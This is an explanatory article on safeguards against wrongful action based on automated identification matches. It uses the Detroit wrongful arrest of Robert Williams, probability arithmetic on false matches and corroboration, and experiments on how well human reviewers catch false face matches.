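# Protecting people wrongly flagged by automated identification: corroboration rules, independent checks and review before action

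## How a computer match becomes an arrest or a decision

Automated identification uses software to work out who someone is by comparing information such as a photograph, fingerprint, number plate or name with a database of known people. Police use it to look for suspects, and benefit agencies use it to find claimants whose records disagree. The software can check far more records than a detective or clerk could, but it sometimes flags the wrong person. A wrong flag does little harm until somebody acts on it by making an arrest, stopping a car or cutting off a payment. Police forces, courts and agencies have introduced safeguards that apply before anyone acts on a flag.

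Face recognition shows the process most clearly, partly because a lawsuit in Detroit brought the internal records of one search into the open.

### The steps of a search

A face search begins with a probe image, the picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. The operator may edit it first, usually just by cropping. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, sets out what the software does next. It finds the face, resizes it and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of the features. It then compares that template with those stored for every picture in the gallery, the database of known people, and gives each pair a similarity score. A higher score means a closer resemblance, but the score is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. Each product has its own scale.

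Depending on its settings, the system shows the operator either only the pictures that score above a threshold or a candidate list of fixed length, with the most similar pictures first. A high threshold produces fewer false matches (matches between two different people) but misses more true ones.

A human examiner looks through the computer's candidates and picks one or none. A chosen candidate goes to an investigator as a lead, which is a reason to look into someone but not proof of who they are. The investigator is supposed to look for other evidence before anyone acts.

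In the United States, police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. This standard requires more than a hunch but much less than the proof needed for a conviction. When police seek a warrant, a magistrate decides whether the facts they swear to meet the standard.

A search that returns a fixed-length list, sorted by score, always puts someone at the top, whether or not the person sought is in the gallery. If that person is absent, every candidate is wrong. If the person is present, and listed once among 243 different people, the other 242 are still wrong, which King calculates as an error rate of about 99.6% at best. The people near the top also tend to be look-alikes, because the search ranks people by resemblance. Larger galleries make this worse. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups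 Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which the scores of wrong people rose as galleries grew, while the scores of right people hardly changed.

A search differs from a one-to-one check, in which a phone or passport gate compares a face with a single stored picture of the person the user claims to be. Suppose that pictures of two different people score above the threshold once in a million comparisons. An impostor at the gate would then have a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, while a search of 49 million photographs at the same threshold would produce about 49 false matches. High accuracy at unlocking phones or checking passports is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a search.

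### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave police five videos and three stills. On 8 March 2019 the Detroit police sent the stills to the Michigan State Police, which runs face searches for local forces.

Jennifer Coulson, an examiner there, chose one still and cropped out the other people. King estimates that the face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that the chance of a false match rises significantly below 35 pixels. The State Police had no fixed standard that would have ruled the picture out. Coulson's manager said in *The videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023) that examiners judge for themselves whether they can see enough of the face to compare it.

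The gallery held about 49 million photographs, more than the number of people in it, because it kept expired driving licences alongside current ones, as well as arrest and prison pictures. Two algorithms searched it and each returned 243 candidates, so Coulson had 486 pictures to consider. Howard testified that the State Police had set no minimum score and that any search that produced results returned 243 of them, however poor the lowest-ranked match. A third search, of an FBI database, returned no candidates.

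Robert Williams, who lived in a Detroit suburb, was ninth on one algorithm's list and absent from the other's. The listed photograph came from an expired licence. His newer licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither algorithm listed it. King thinks that omission alone should have made the match look doubtful.

In *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner described working down a list picture by picture, comparing features such as noses, lips and ears. With a poor probe image, she would typically go through about the first 150, but she could not recall how many she had compared that day. She could see the scores but did not use them, and she did not check whether the licence was current. When a lawyer asked what she had done with the knowledge that Williams was missing from the second list, she said, "Nothing." Her written comparison covered 13 features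 of the head and neck, and by King's count it marked eight as at least partly hidden or not visible. In his view, a face at that resolution shows skin tone, sex and general appearance, but not enough detail to single out one man.

At noon on 11 March Coulson sent her lead report to a senior colleague for review, without the candidate lists or her notes on the features. The colleague sent back approval at 12:04. Howard said reviewers could open the original search and did so perhaps half the time, though nobody expected them to.

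The report sent to Detroit stated in capitals that it was only an investigative lead and "not probable cause to arrest". Detroit's intelligence unit forwarded it to the detective without comparing the two faces.

On 30 July the detective then in charge, Donald Bussa, arranged for Katherine Johnston, who worked for the shop's security contractor, to be shown six photographs, including one of Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same footage that the police already had. She picked Williams. His lawyers, who included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that another detective had told Johnston about the face recognition match, that she held a still from the video while choosing, and that Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood close by. They also allege that a sales assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about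 25 seconds, but that Bussa never managed to show the photographs to anyone who had been in the shop.

Bussa wrote in his warrant request that face recognition had returned "a hit". The complaint alleges that he did not mention Johnston's absence from the scene, the quality of the picture or the expired licence. A sergeant from a timekeeping office signed the request, the county prosecutor's office authorised it, and a magistrate approved the warrant in August 2019. Nobody had checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. His lawyers say he was driving home from work, outside Detroit.

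Police arrested Williams on 9 January 2020 in his driveway, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The next day, two investigators showed him the still. According to the complaint, he held it up beside his face and they could then see he was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest. The ACLU's case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face recognition match.

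The lawsuit ended with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), which put into effect a settlement that bound Detroit to new rules on face searches. The city also paid $300,000, according to the Associated Press report *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The public court file does not confirm the amount because the parties blacked out the attachment on damages.

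### Where safeguards act

Indirect safeguards aim to influence how the person acting on a match behaves. The most common is a duty to find corroboration, meaning further evidence that links the flagged person to the event. Others include warnings, training, audits and liability for damages. None of these requires anyone else to review the case before the arrest, so they depend on the officer knowing the rule and either following it or fearing the consequences of breaking it.

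Independent verification is a second examination of the match or the facts by a person or source that the first result has not influenced. In a blind check, which is a strict form of this, the checker does not know what the system or an earlier examiner concluded.

Pre-action review requires a person other than the one who wants to act to examine the individual case and approve it before anything happens to the person flagged. This reviewer might not be independent in the sense above, and a second examiner might not have the power to stop an arrest. Rules often mix these types. Detroit's current rules, for example, require several signatures on a lead as well as further evidence before an arrest.

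| Step | Safeguard that can act there | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the probe image | Minimum image quality | System setting or indirect |
| Searching the gallery | Threshold, smaller gallery | System setting |
| Selecting a candidate | Second examiner who does not know the first one's choice | Independent verification |
| Sending the lead | Warning on the report, training of those who receive it | Indirect |
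| Further inquiry | Duty to find corroboration | Indirect |
| Asking to act | Approval by a supervisor, prosecutor or magistrate | Pre-action review |
| After the action | Audit, discipline, damages | Indirect |

Several of these safeguards were nominally present in the Williams case. The lead carried a warning, and four people or offices other than the examiner and the detective approved some stage: the State Police reviewer, the sergeant, the prosecutor's office and the magistrate. But the State Police reviewer started from one photograph that a colleague had already chosen, so the check was far from blind. The prosecutor and the magistrate worked from the detective's account and, according to the complaint, never received the video, so they could catch only the errors that account revealed.

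The line-up failed in a different way. It lacked independence, although it counted as corroboration on paper because a second person had picked the same man. Evidence is independent if it is no more likely to point at an innocent person when the system has picked that person. Johnston was comparing faces with the same footage that had produced the probe image, and the search had put Williams forward because he resembled the man in it. An innocent look-alike was bound to do well in that test. Williams's whereabouts on the day, or a fingerprint from the shop, would have been independent, because neither depends on whether he looks like the thief.

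One case cannot show how often such safeguards fail. Lawsuits reveal failures, but nobody sues over a lead that a careful reviewer rejected.

### Automation bias

The usual explanation for arrests like this one is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. King concluded that the detectives gave the lead too much weight. Williams put it more bluntly in *It didn't make sense at all*, a report on the settlement by the radio station Michigan Public: "They thought this was some type of magic."

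That explanation fits the detective better than the examiner, Coulson, who disregarded the scores and relied on her own eye. The search results were also inconsistent. One algorithm left Williams out, the FBI search returned nobody, and his newer photograph matched nothing, but police acted on the one result that gave them a name. This looks at least as much like a wish to find a match as like deference to a computer. Garvie (2023), in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, lists that wish among the biases that can affect people who review candidates, along with a tendency to confirm an existing theory and overconfidence in one's own skill with faces. Warning reviewers not to trust the software does not address that overconfidence.

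### Fingerprints, number plates and names

Other kinds of matching follow the same chain, with some steps shorter or missing. A fingerprint search also returns a ranked list, which an examiner compares with the print from the scene. A number-plate camera reads the characters and checks them against a list of wanted vehicles. Even an exact match can be misleading if the camera misread a letter, the list is out of date or the wanted person has sold the car. An officer may have only seconds to check the match before stopping the car.

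Name matching compares names, birth dates and similar details across files, such as benefit claims and wage records, and a threshold sets how much spellings may differ. A match may lead to a letter that ends a payment. If software sends that letter automatically, nobody has selected the candidate or made further inquiries, and the first person to examine the match may be the person whose payment ended.

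## What probability says about a second piece of evidence

Arithmetic partly determines how far to trust a match and how much a second piece of evidence adds. One example with illustrative numbers covers most of that arithmetic.

If police search a gallery of 1 million people using a threshold that pairs of different people pass once in a million comparisons, each search produces one false match on average. That rate is plausible for good photographs. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) lists 0.0001%, or one in a million, as an example false positive rate for face recognition on high-quality images. Multiplying the rate by the gallery size correctly estimates the number of false matches per search for most algorithms, according to *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a paper from NIST, the U.S. standards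 institute that tests these products. The estimate is wrong for a significant minority, some of which hold the rate of false matches per search steady as the gallery grows.

The culprit is in the gallery half the time, and the search finds them 90% of those times. Over 100 searches, police get 45 right flags and 100 wrong ones, so 31% of flags are right. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the general formula:

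$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{rs}{rs + nq}$$

Here $r$ is the expected number of culprits in the gallery (0.5), $s$ is the chance that the search flags a culprit who is there (0.9), $n$ is the number of people searched, and $q$ is the chance that the search flags a given innocent person. With $nq = 1$, the result is 0.45/1.45.

In the example, an innocent person has only a one-in-a-million chance of matching, but 69% of the people flagged are still innocent because the search covered a million people. A detective who concluded from the one-in-a-million figure that a suspect was almost certainly guilty would be making a mistake that statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

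The 31% is an average over all flags. When a search returns exactly one match, that match is right about 45% of the time, and when it returns three, each has about a 24% chance of being right. The average also depends heavily on how often the culprit is in the gallery. It would be 47% if the culprit were always there and 8% if they were there in one search out of ten. Police usually have no way of knowing how often the culprit is there. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) similarly argues that nobody can state error rates in real use without knowing how often police search for people who are not enrolled.

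A stricter threshold can make a flag more likely to be right before anyone looks for more evidence. If it cut false matches to one in every ten searches and still found 80% of the culprits who were in the gallery, 80% of flags would be right. This works only when the pictures are good. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using clear booking photographs and then reduced the probe faces to 14 by 14 pixels. Fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery still scored above the threshold.

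### What a second piece of evidence adds

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the flagged person is the right one, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are not. Multiplying the prior odds that the person is the right one by this ratio gives the odds after taking the evidence into account.

In the example, 45 flags are right and 100 are wrong, so the odds that a flag is right are 0.45 to 1. Suppose police check where each flagged person was at the time of the crime, and the check clears 95% of the innocent people and none of the culprits. A culprit is then 20 times as likely as an innocent person to remain flagged, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. The check leaves 5 wrong flags and all 45 right ones, so 90% of the remaining flags are right. A check that clears only half of the innocent people has a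 likelihood ratio of 2 and leaves 50 wrong flags, so 47% of the remaining flags are right. Both checks would count as corroboration under a rule that requires only "further evidence".

Weak evidence can add up. Five independent facts with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 32, bringing the share to 94%. But facts about a person tend to be correlated. Someone who lives near a shop probably also shops nearby and carries a phone that connects to the local mast, so counting these as three independent facts overstates the evidence. Pollanen roughly estimates that a year of daily observations carries only as much information as six independent ones if the correlation between them lasts about 30 days.

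Investigators can also overstate the evidence by choosing what to count after they have looked. Pollanen imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes, each of which matches an innocent person half a percent of the time. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if any 15 matches are enough, the system flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. A detective who searches a flagged person's life for anything that fits does something similar on a smaller scale. With 20 possible facts, each true of 5% of innocent people and independent of one another, 64% of innocent people would have at least one, so finding one would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6.

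### Why resemblance is weak support for resemblance

In the Williams case the second piece of evidence was a choice from six photographs. How much such a choice is worth depends on how the suspect got into the line-up. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time, and pick an innocent suspect whom police found through an unrelated tip 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 20. An innocent suspect whom a search chose out of a million people for looking like the culprit is much easier to mistake for them. If witnesses pick that person 30% of the time, the ratio is 2, even though the witness is just as careful and gives the same answer. (In the line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues, the ratio for look-alikes from the largest gallery works out at about 2.7.)

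Medical statisticians face the same problem with repeated tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says that assuming two tests are independent is defensible only if they have different biological bases, such as inspecting tissue by eye and testing for genetic material.

A choice from a line-up is even weaker evidence when the gallery is large. If one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness, a gallery of 500 people has about a 0.5% chance of containing such a person. A gallery of a million would contain about ten such people.

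Argueta and colleagues measured the effect with booking photographs of African-American men. They treated each of eight men as the culprit, removed his own pictures from the gallery, and recorded how similar the top-ranked wrong person was to him, on a scale where identical faces score 1. The average rose from 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images to 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with 24,000. The look-alikes' similarity to the innocent "fillers" who would appear beside them in a line-up stayed roughly flat, so a witness would have no more reason than before to pick a filler instead. Eight men is a small sample, and the step from 5,000 to 24,000 narrowly missed statistical significance, although the overall trend was significant. The results depend mostly on how many people in the gallery share the culprit's demographic group, so adding women changes little for a male culprit.

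Close look-alikes are not rare. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) used software to compare the faces of 15,455 people from a set without twins. It found that 39.8% had at least one look-alike who scored at least as similar to them as the average pair of identical twins do to each other. At a much stricter cut-off, the figure fell to 1.5%. The set was too small to give a rate for the general population.

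A larger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, but that gain has to be large to outweigh the extra false matches. If doubling the example's gallery raised the chance that it contained the culprit from 50% to 60%, the share of correct flags would still fall from 31% to 21%.

Running a second algorithm also tests resemblance, and the evidence for it is more encouraging. Pangelinan and colleagues trained ten versions of one face matcher and checked how often they ranked the same person first. With good photographs of people who were not in the gallery, two versions named the same wrong person in about 35% to 40% of searches. If they had picked wrong people at random, they would almost never have agreed. When the person was in the gallery, two versions agreed practically every time, so agreement between two versions has a likelihood ratio of between 2.5 and 3. All ten named the same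 wrong person in only 6% to 8% of searches, so agreement among all ten has a ratio of between about 12 and 18.

Agreement among many matchers can be fairly strong evidence, mainly because it filters out errors peculiar to any one of them. It offers less protection to a person who closely resembles the culprit. The galleries in this experiment held at most about 13,000 people, and the researchers warn that a larger one gives the matchers more chances to agree on the same look-alike. The ten matchers also shared a design and training data, and nobody has yet tested whether a more varied set would do better.

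### Evidence that can clear someone

The location check worked in the example because it could come out in the suspect's favour, and other facts can too. If the person in the video is 15 centimetres taller than the suspect, or has a tattoo that the suspect has never had, police have the wrong person. A height check might clear only half of innocent suspects, but it clears those almost completely, so it is worth doing even though passing it does not make a suspect much more likely to be guilty.

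A tattoo can be independent evidence even when it appears in the same picture as the face. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that people can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. If the algorithm ignored the tattoo, an innocent person it selected is no more likely than anyone else to have a matching one.

A detective may become more confident on learning that a suspect has a criminal record or lives in the right part of town, but few would drop a case because the suspect had no record. If police would go ahead whatever a check revealed, the check screens out neither innocent nor guilty suspects, so the fact that it was done has a likelihood ratio of 1. Argueta and colleagues describe a case in which a fact that pointed away from a suspect did not prevent her arrest. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for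 a crime committed when she was eight months pregnant, although the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy.

DNA from the scene can both clear people and identify them, and it is far more specific than a face. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) recounts a decades-long dispute among statisticians over whether a match loses value when police found the suspect by searching a database. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended in 1996 that experts divide the likelihood ratio by the size of the database. Most Bayesian statisticians, who treat evidence as a way of updating earlier odds, reject this. They account for the number of people searched in the starting odds, because each person in a large database begins with low odds of being the culprit.

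In the example, each of the million people in the gallery starts with odds of about 1 to 2 million. A face match multiplies those odds by 900,000 (0.9 divided by one in a million), giving 0.45 to 1, as before. With DNA, the chance of a coincidental match is around one in 10^12, so the same calculation gives odds of about 500,000 to 1. Pollanen concludes that both sides were right about different situations. The size of a DNA database barely matters because searching a million profiles hardly ever produces a coincidental match, but database size matters a great deal when false matches are common.

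### Two reviewers who make the same mistakes

Instead of looking for new evidence, an agency can ask a second person to check the match. Suppose a match goes ahead only if two reviewers both accept it. Each misses a share $e$ of the false matches, and their mistakes have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together. The share of false matches that both miss is

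$$e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$$

If two reviewers each miss 20% of cases ($e = 0.2$) and their errors are independent, 4% of cases get past both. That rises to 12% if their errors have a correlation of $r = 0.5$, and to 20% if $r = 1$, the same as with one reviewer alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) generalizes this to two reviewers with different error rates.

The correlation matters most for the false matches that the first reviewer missed, which most need a second look. At $r = 0.5$, the second reviewer misses 60% of them, rather than 20%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where a second test is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first if the two tests' results are positively dependent. Close look-alikes are hard for anyone to tell apart, so some correlation between reviewers seems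 unavoidable even if they never speak to each other.

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, illustrate the loss with a stool test that detected 90% of bowel cancers. Doing the test twice would detect 99% if the results were independent, but 94.5% at a correlation of 0.5. In the patients they studied the correlation was 0.667, and the repeat test found no additional cancers. (There were only ten cancers, so this is a rough estimate.)

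It can therefore make sense to choose a second reviewer who is less skilled but more independent. One who misses 30% of false matches, with errors uncorrelated with the first reviewer's, would reduce shared misses to 6%, half the figure for a colleague as skilled as the first at $r = 0.5$. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cautions that a more independent checker may make so many more mistakes that the total rises. It also notes that the correlation term is often the smaller of the two, but this does not hold for fairly accurate reviewers. At $e = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$, the shared misses are 2.6%, about ten times the figure under independence.

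The formula also treats $e$ as fixed, but $e$ may depend on what the second person sees. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found that second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching.

### Comparing a rule with a review

A simple model puts corroboration rules and pre-action review on the same scale:

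$$\text{wrongful actions left} = \text{false matches} \times (1 - a \cdot d)$$

Here $a$ is how often people apply the safeguard and $d$ is how often it then catches the error. The values below are again illustrative.

| Safeguard | a | d | Wrongful actions left per 100 false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent corroboration, sought a third of the time | 0.33 | 0.95 | 68 |
| Independent corroboration, sought 84% of the time | 0.84 | 0.95 | 20 |
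| Weak corroboration, always sought | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Careful review of every case | 1 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Perfunctory review of every case | 1 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Two reviewers of every case, r = 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 12 |

If officers follow a corroboration rule only a third of the time, at least two-thirds of the errors remain, however good the required evidence is. The review catches a smaller share of the errors it examines but many more errors overall, because it examines all of them. Officers would have to follow the corroboration rule 84% of the time to catch as many.

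The advantage depends on genuine review. If a supervisor approves nearly everything, $a = 1$ on paper but $d$ is very low. In this example, a review that caught fewer than about 32% of errors would do worse than the neglected rule.

Safeguards also reject correct matches. The reviewers Edakoth and colleagues tested accepted 8.5% to 21% of false matches but recognised only 67% of true ones. A reviewer who recognised 67% of true matches, with $e = 0.2$, would pass 30 of the example's 45 right flags and 20 of its 100 wrong ones. The share of right flags would rise to 60%, but the reviewer would miss 15 culprits. Two such reviewers working independently would pass about 20 right flags and 4 wrong ones. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same trade-off in medicine, where requiring two positive tests reduces false alarms but misses more disease. Requiring corroboration also stops police from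 acting against a guilty suspect when there is no other evidence to find, although they can return to the lead if something turns up.

The model needs values for $a$ and $d$ that only records and experiments can supply, and it treats them as unrelated when they probably are not. Officers may be most tempted to skip further inquiry when the match looks convincing, as it does with a close look-alike. A rule could then have a decent average for $a$ and still fail in the cases that matter most. Adding a reviewer may also change how others work, for instance if detectives check less because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes.

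A calculation also cannot settle how many lost leads are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful arrest. Pangelinan and colleagues leave that choice to whoever runs the system. American courts have not attached a percentage to probable cause, so whether a 47% chance of having the right person would justify an arrest remains a matter of judgment.

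## Experiments on people who review face matches

The protection a review gives depends on how often the reviewer notices that a match is wrong. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which photographs show the same person, whereas a police force may never learn of its mistakes. Most of the volunteers have had no training in comparing faces, but this is less of a limitation because many people who check faces for a living do no better.

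### How often untrained reviewers catch a false match

In a 2026 study, Edakoth and colleagues tested 801 volunteers on false matches made by four commercial algorithms. Each algorithm compared good-quality photographs of about 2,000 people. The researchers sorted the pairs of different people into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. Pairs in the loosest band passed a threshold that lets through 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people, but not one that lets through 1 in 10,000. The middle band ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the strictest from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. From each band, the researchers took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs, which should be about the hardest for a person to tell apart.

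Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each band and three true matches. The true matches were also hard, with the lowest scores that still passed the strictest threshold. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the photographs showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person. They had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's conclusion. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

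The volunteers correctly accepted 67% of the true matches. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band, about 10% in the middle band and 21% in the strictest. A volunteer was therefore about eight times as likely to accept a true match as a false one from the loosest band, but only about three times as likely when the false one came from the strictest, which makes acceptance weak evidence that a match in that band is true.

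The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but some made mistakes that were harder to spot. In the strictest band, the volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on more of the same features as people do, which would make their errors more convincing. They want agencies to consider this when choosing software, since the usual accuracy tests don't measure it. The idea is sensible, but each percentage is based on only three pairs of faces, so one pair of exceptional lookalikes could account for much of the difference. With 801 volunteers, the study measured precisely how difficult the strictest band's nine different pairs were, but other pairs could be easier or harder.

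### Sensitivity and response bias

Researchers in this field usually describe a reviewer with two numbers, sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell true matches from false ones. It is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises with skill. Response bias, usually measured by the criterion, c, is how readily the reviewer says "same" when in doubt. If two reviewers have the same sensitivity, the one less ready to say "same" will accept fewer false matches but also reject more true ones.

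If $H$ is the share of true matches a reviewer accepts and $F$ is the share of false matches, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A positive $c$ means a lean towards "different". For the loosest band, $z(0.67)$ is 0.44 and $z(0.085)$ is −1.37, so d′ is 1.81 and c is about 0.46. In the strictest band d′ was 1.24 and c was 0.18.

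The volunteers leaned towards "different" throughout, perhaps because three-quarters of the pairs they saw were false matches. The drop in c for the strictest pairs came from faces that were harder to tell apart. The volunteers can hardly have become more lenient with those pairs, because all the pairs came in random order and nobody told them which band a pair belonged to. The researchers used the same true matches in the calculation for every band, so $H$ stayed fixed and any rise in $F$ had to lower both numbers.

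### Whether strict thresholds backfire

Edakoth and colleagues warn that a strict threshold has an "unintended consequence" because the errors that get past it are harder for people to catch. They think this raises the risk in uses such as law enforcement. In their discussion, they overstate the drop in detection, saying that rates fell by more than half. Detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, while the rate of wrong acceptances more than doubled.

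The warning should also be weighed against the errors that a strict threshold removes. The table applies the study's acceptance rates to a million comparisons between different people.

| Threshold lets through | False matches sent to the reviewer | False matches the reviewer accepts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11 to 12 | 88% to 89% |
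| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 to 3 | 71% to 79% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 at most | unknown |

At the loosest setting, for example, 900 of the 1,000 false matches come from the loosest band, 90 from the middle band and 9 from the strictest. The remaining false match would pass even the one-in-a-million threshold. The study did not test pairs that pass this threshold, so the ranges assume that reviewers accept between 21% and 100% of them.

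Tightening the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes the reviewer less effective but cuts the number of errors that get past both software and reviewer by a factor of 30 to 40. The number falls whatever the exact percentages, because every pair that passes a strict threshold would also pass a loose one, so the strict setting simply leaves the reviewer with fewer false matches.

Making the system more reliable could still backfire if reviewers became less careful as a result, and there is some evidence that they do. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half when only a tenth were. Even so, doubling the miss rate would not cancel a tenfold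 cut in errors. The experiment also suggests that the volunteers in the 2026 study, who saw mostly false matches, were more alert than reviewers would be if their system were usually right.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Each algorithm made a little over 2 million comparisons, so the loosest band should have held about 2,000 false matches and the strictest about 20. Three pairs from the top of a band of 2,000 are much harder than the typical pair in it, so the figure of 88 is probably too high. In other ways, the volunteers' task was easier than real work because the photographs were clear, they judged one pair at a time with no candidate list, and a set of 2,000 people is too small to contain the closest look-alikes. In a gallery of a million people, a one-in-a-million threshold yields about one false match per search, and these matches all come from the range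 that nobody tested. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse there.

A strict threshold can also lose true matches. The four algorithms missed 1% or fewer at every setting, but they were tested on good photographs. Pangelinan and colleagues' experiment with shrunken faces shows how badly a strict threshold can fail on poor ones. The 2026 results give little reason to loosen a strict threshold, but they are a good reason not to rely on a reviewer to catch the false matches it lets through.

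### Candidate lists

This reassurance does not apply to systems like Michigan's, which always return the same number of candidates. With either a better algorithm or a larger gallery, those candidates include closer look-alikes.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave students a passport photograph and eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million Australian passport holders. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the right person. For adults, it had been taken nearly ten years earlier on average. The students had to pick that person or say that nobody matched. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The researchers blame the long gap between photographs for some of the errors. But the students also did badly when the right person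 was absent, which the gap cannot explain. The more likely reason is that software searching a huge database finds more confusing faces than researchers had found by hand for earlier tests.

That software predates the deep-learning algorithms now in use. Clothier and colleagues (2024), whose results Argueta and colleagues summarise, compared lists from older and newer algorithms. They found that people using the newer lists picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and more often picked somebody when they should have picked nobody. A better algorithm is also more likely to put the right person on the list, which makes up for at least some of the drop in correct picks. Nothing makes up for the rise in wrong picks when the culprit is not in the gallery, because the list then contains just as many innocent people as before, and they look more like the culprit.

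Argueta and colleagues also describe a study in which Heyer and colleagues (2018) gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners chose the wrong person more often and the right person less often. Michigan's lists were far longer, with 243 candidates. However, a shorter list leaves out the culprit if the algorithm ranks them low. A list of eight would have left out Robert Williams, who was ranked ninth, but that would have been luck.

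Screen layout may also affect how often people pick the wrong face. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) tested 180 volunteers on lists of 50 faces modelled on the Italian police's system. Volunteers studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list, and they could bring the original back to compare it side by side with any candidate. When the right face was absent, they wrongly picked someone 28% of the time if the faces appeared in a grid, 41% if they appeared in a column of four at a time, and 40% if they appeared one at a time. The difference between the grid and single faces narrowly missed statistical significance. The task also relied partly on memory, which an examiner with the probe image on screen does not need.

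### Training and experience

White and colleagues repeated their test with staff of the Australian Passport Office, allowing 18 seconds per list. They compared 24 officers who checked such lists daily, seven specialist examiners who investigated suspected fraud, and 48 people with no training. The officers and the untrained group both got 48% of the lists right, while the examiners got 69%. Years in the job made no difference within either group of staff, and individual staff scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

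The examiners did better only because they picked the wrong person less often; they missed the right person about as often as everyone else did. This skill would protect people who have been wrongly flagged, but with only seven examiners, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The study also could not separate the effects of training, natural talent and the feedback that specialists get by working together. White and colleagues propose choosing staff by testing how well they match faces, which would help whatever the source of the skill.

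Other research also suggests that experience alone does little to improve accuracy. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that the average person makes errors 20% to 30% of the time when comparing unfamiliar faces, and that many professional groups, including passport officers, do about the same. Knowing that an agency's reviewers are experienced is therefore little help in predicting how many false matches they will catch.

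### Blurred pictures

Reviewers can only compare the details visible in a picture. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) showed 100 students and university employees 320 pairs of police booking photographs. They shrank one photograph in each pair until the pupils were between 30 and 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it to match the other's size. They used software to choose difficult pairs, which showed either two people who looked alike or one person who looked different in each photograph. Volunteers had up to 15 seconds for each pair.

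| Pixels between pupils | Correct, all pairs | Correct, different people | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 70.7% |

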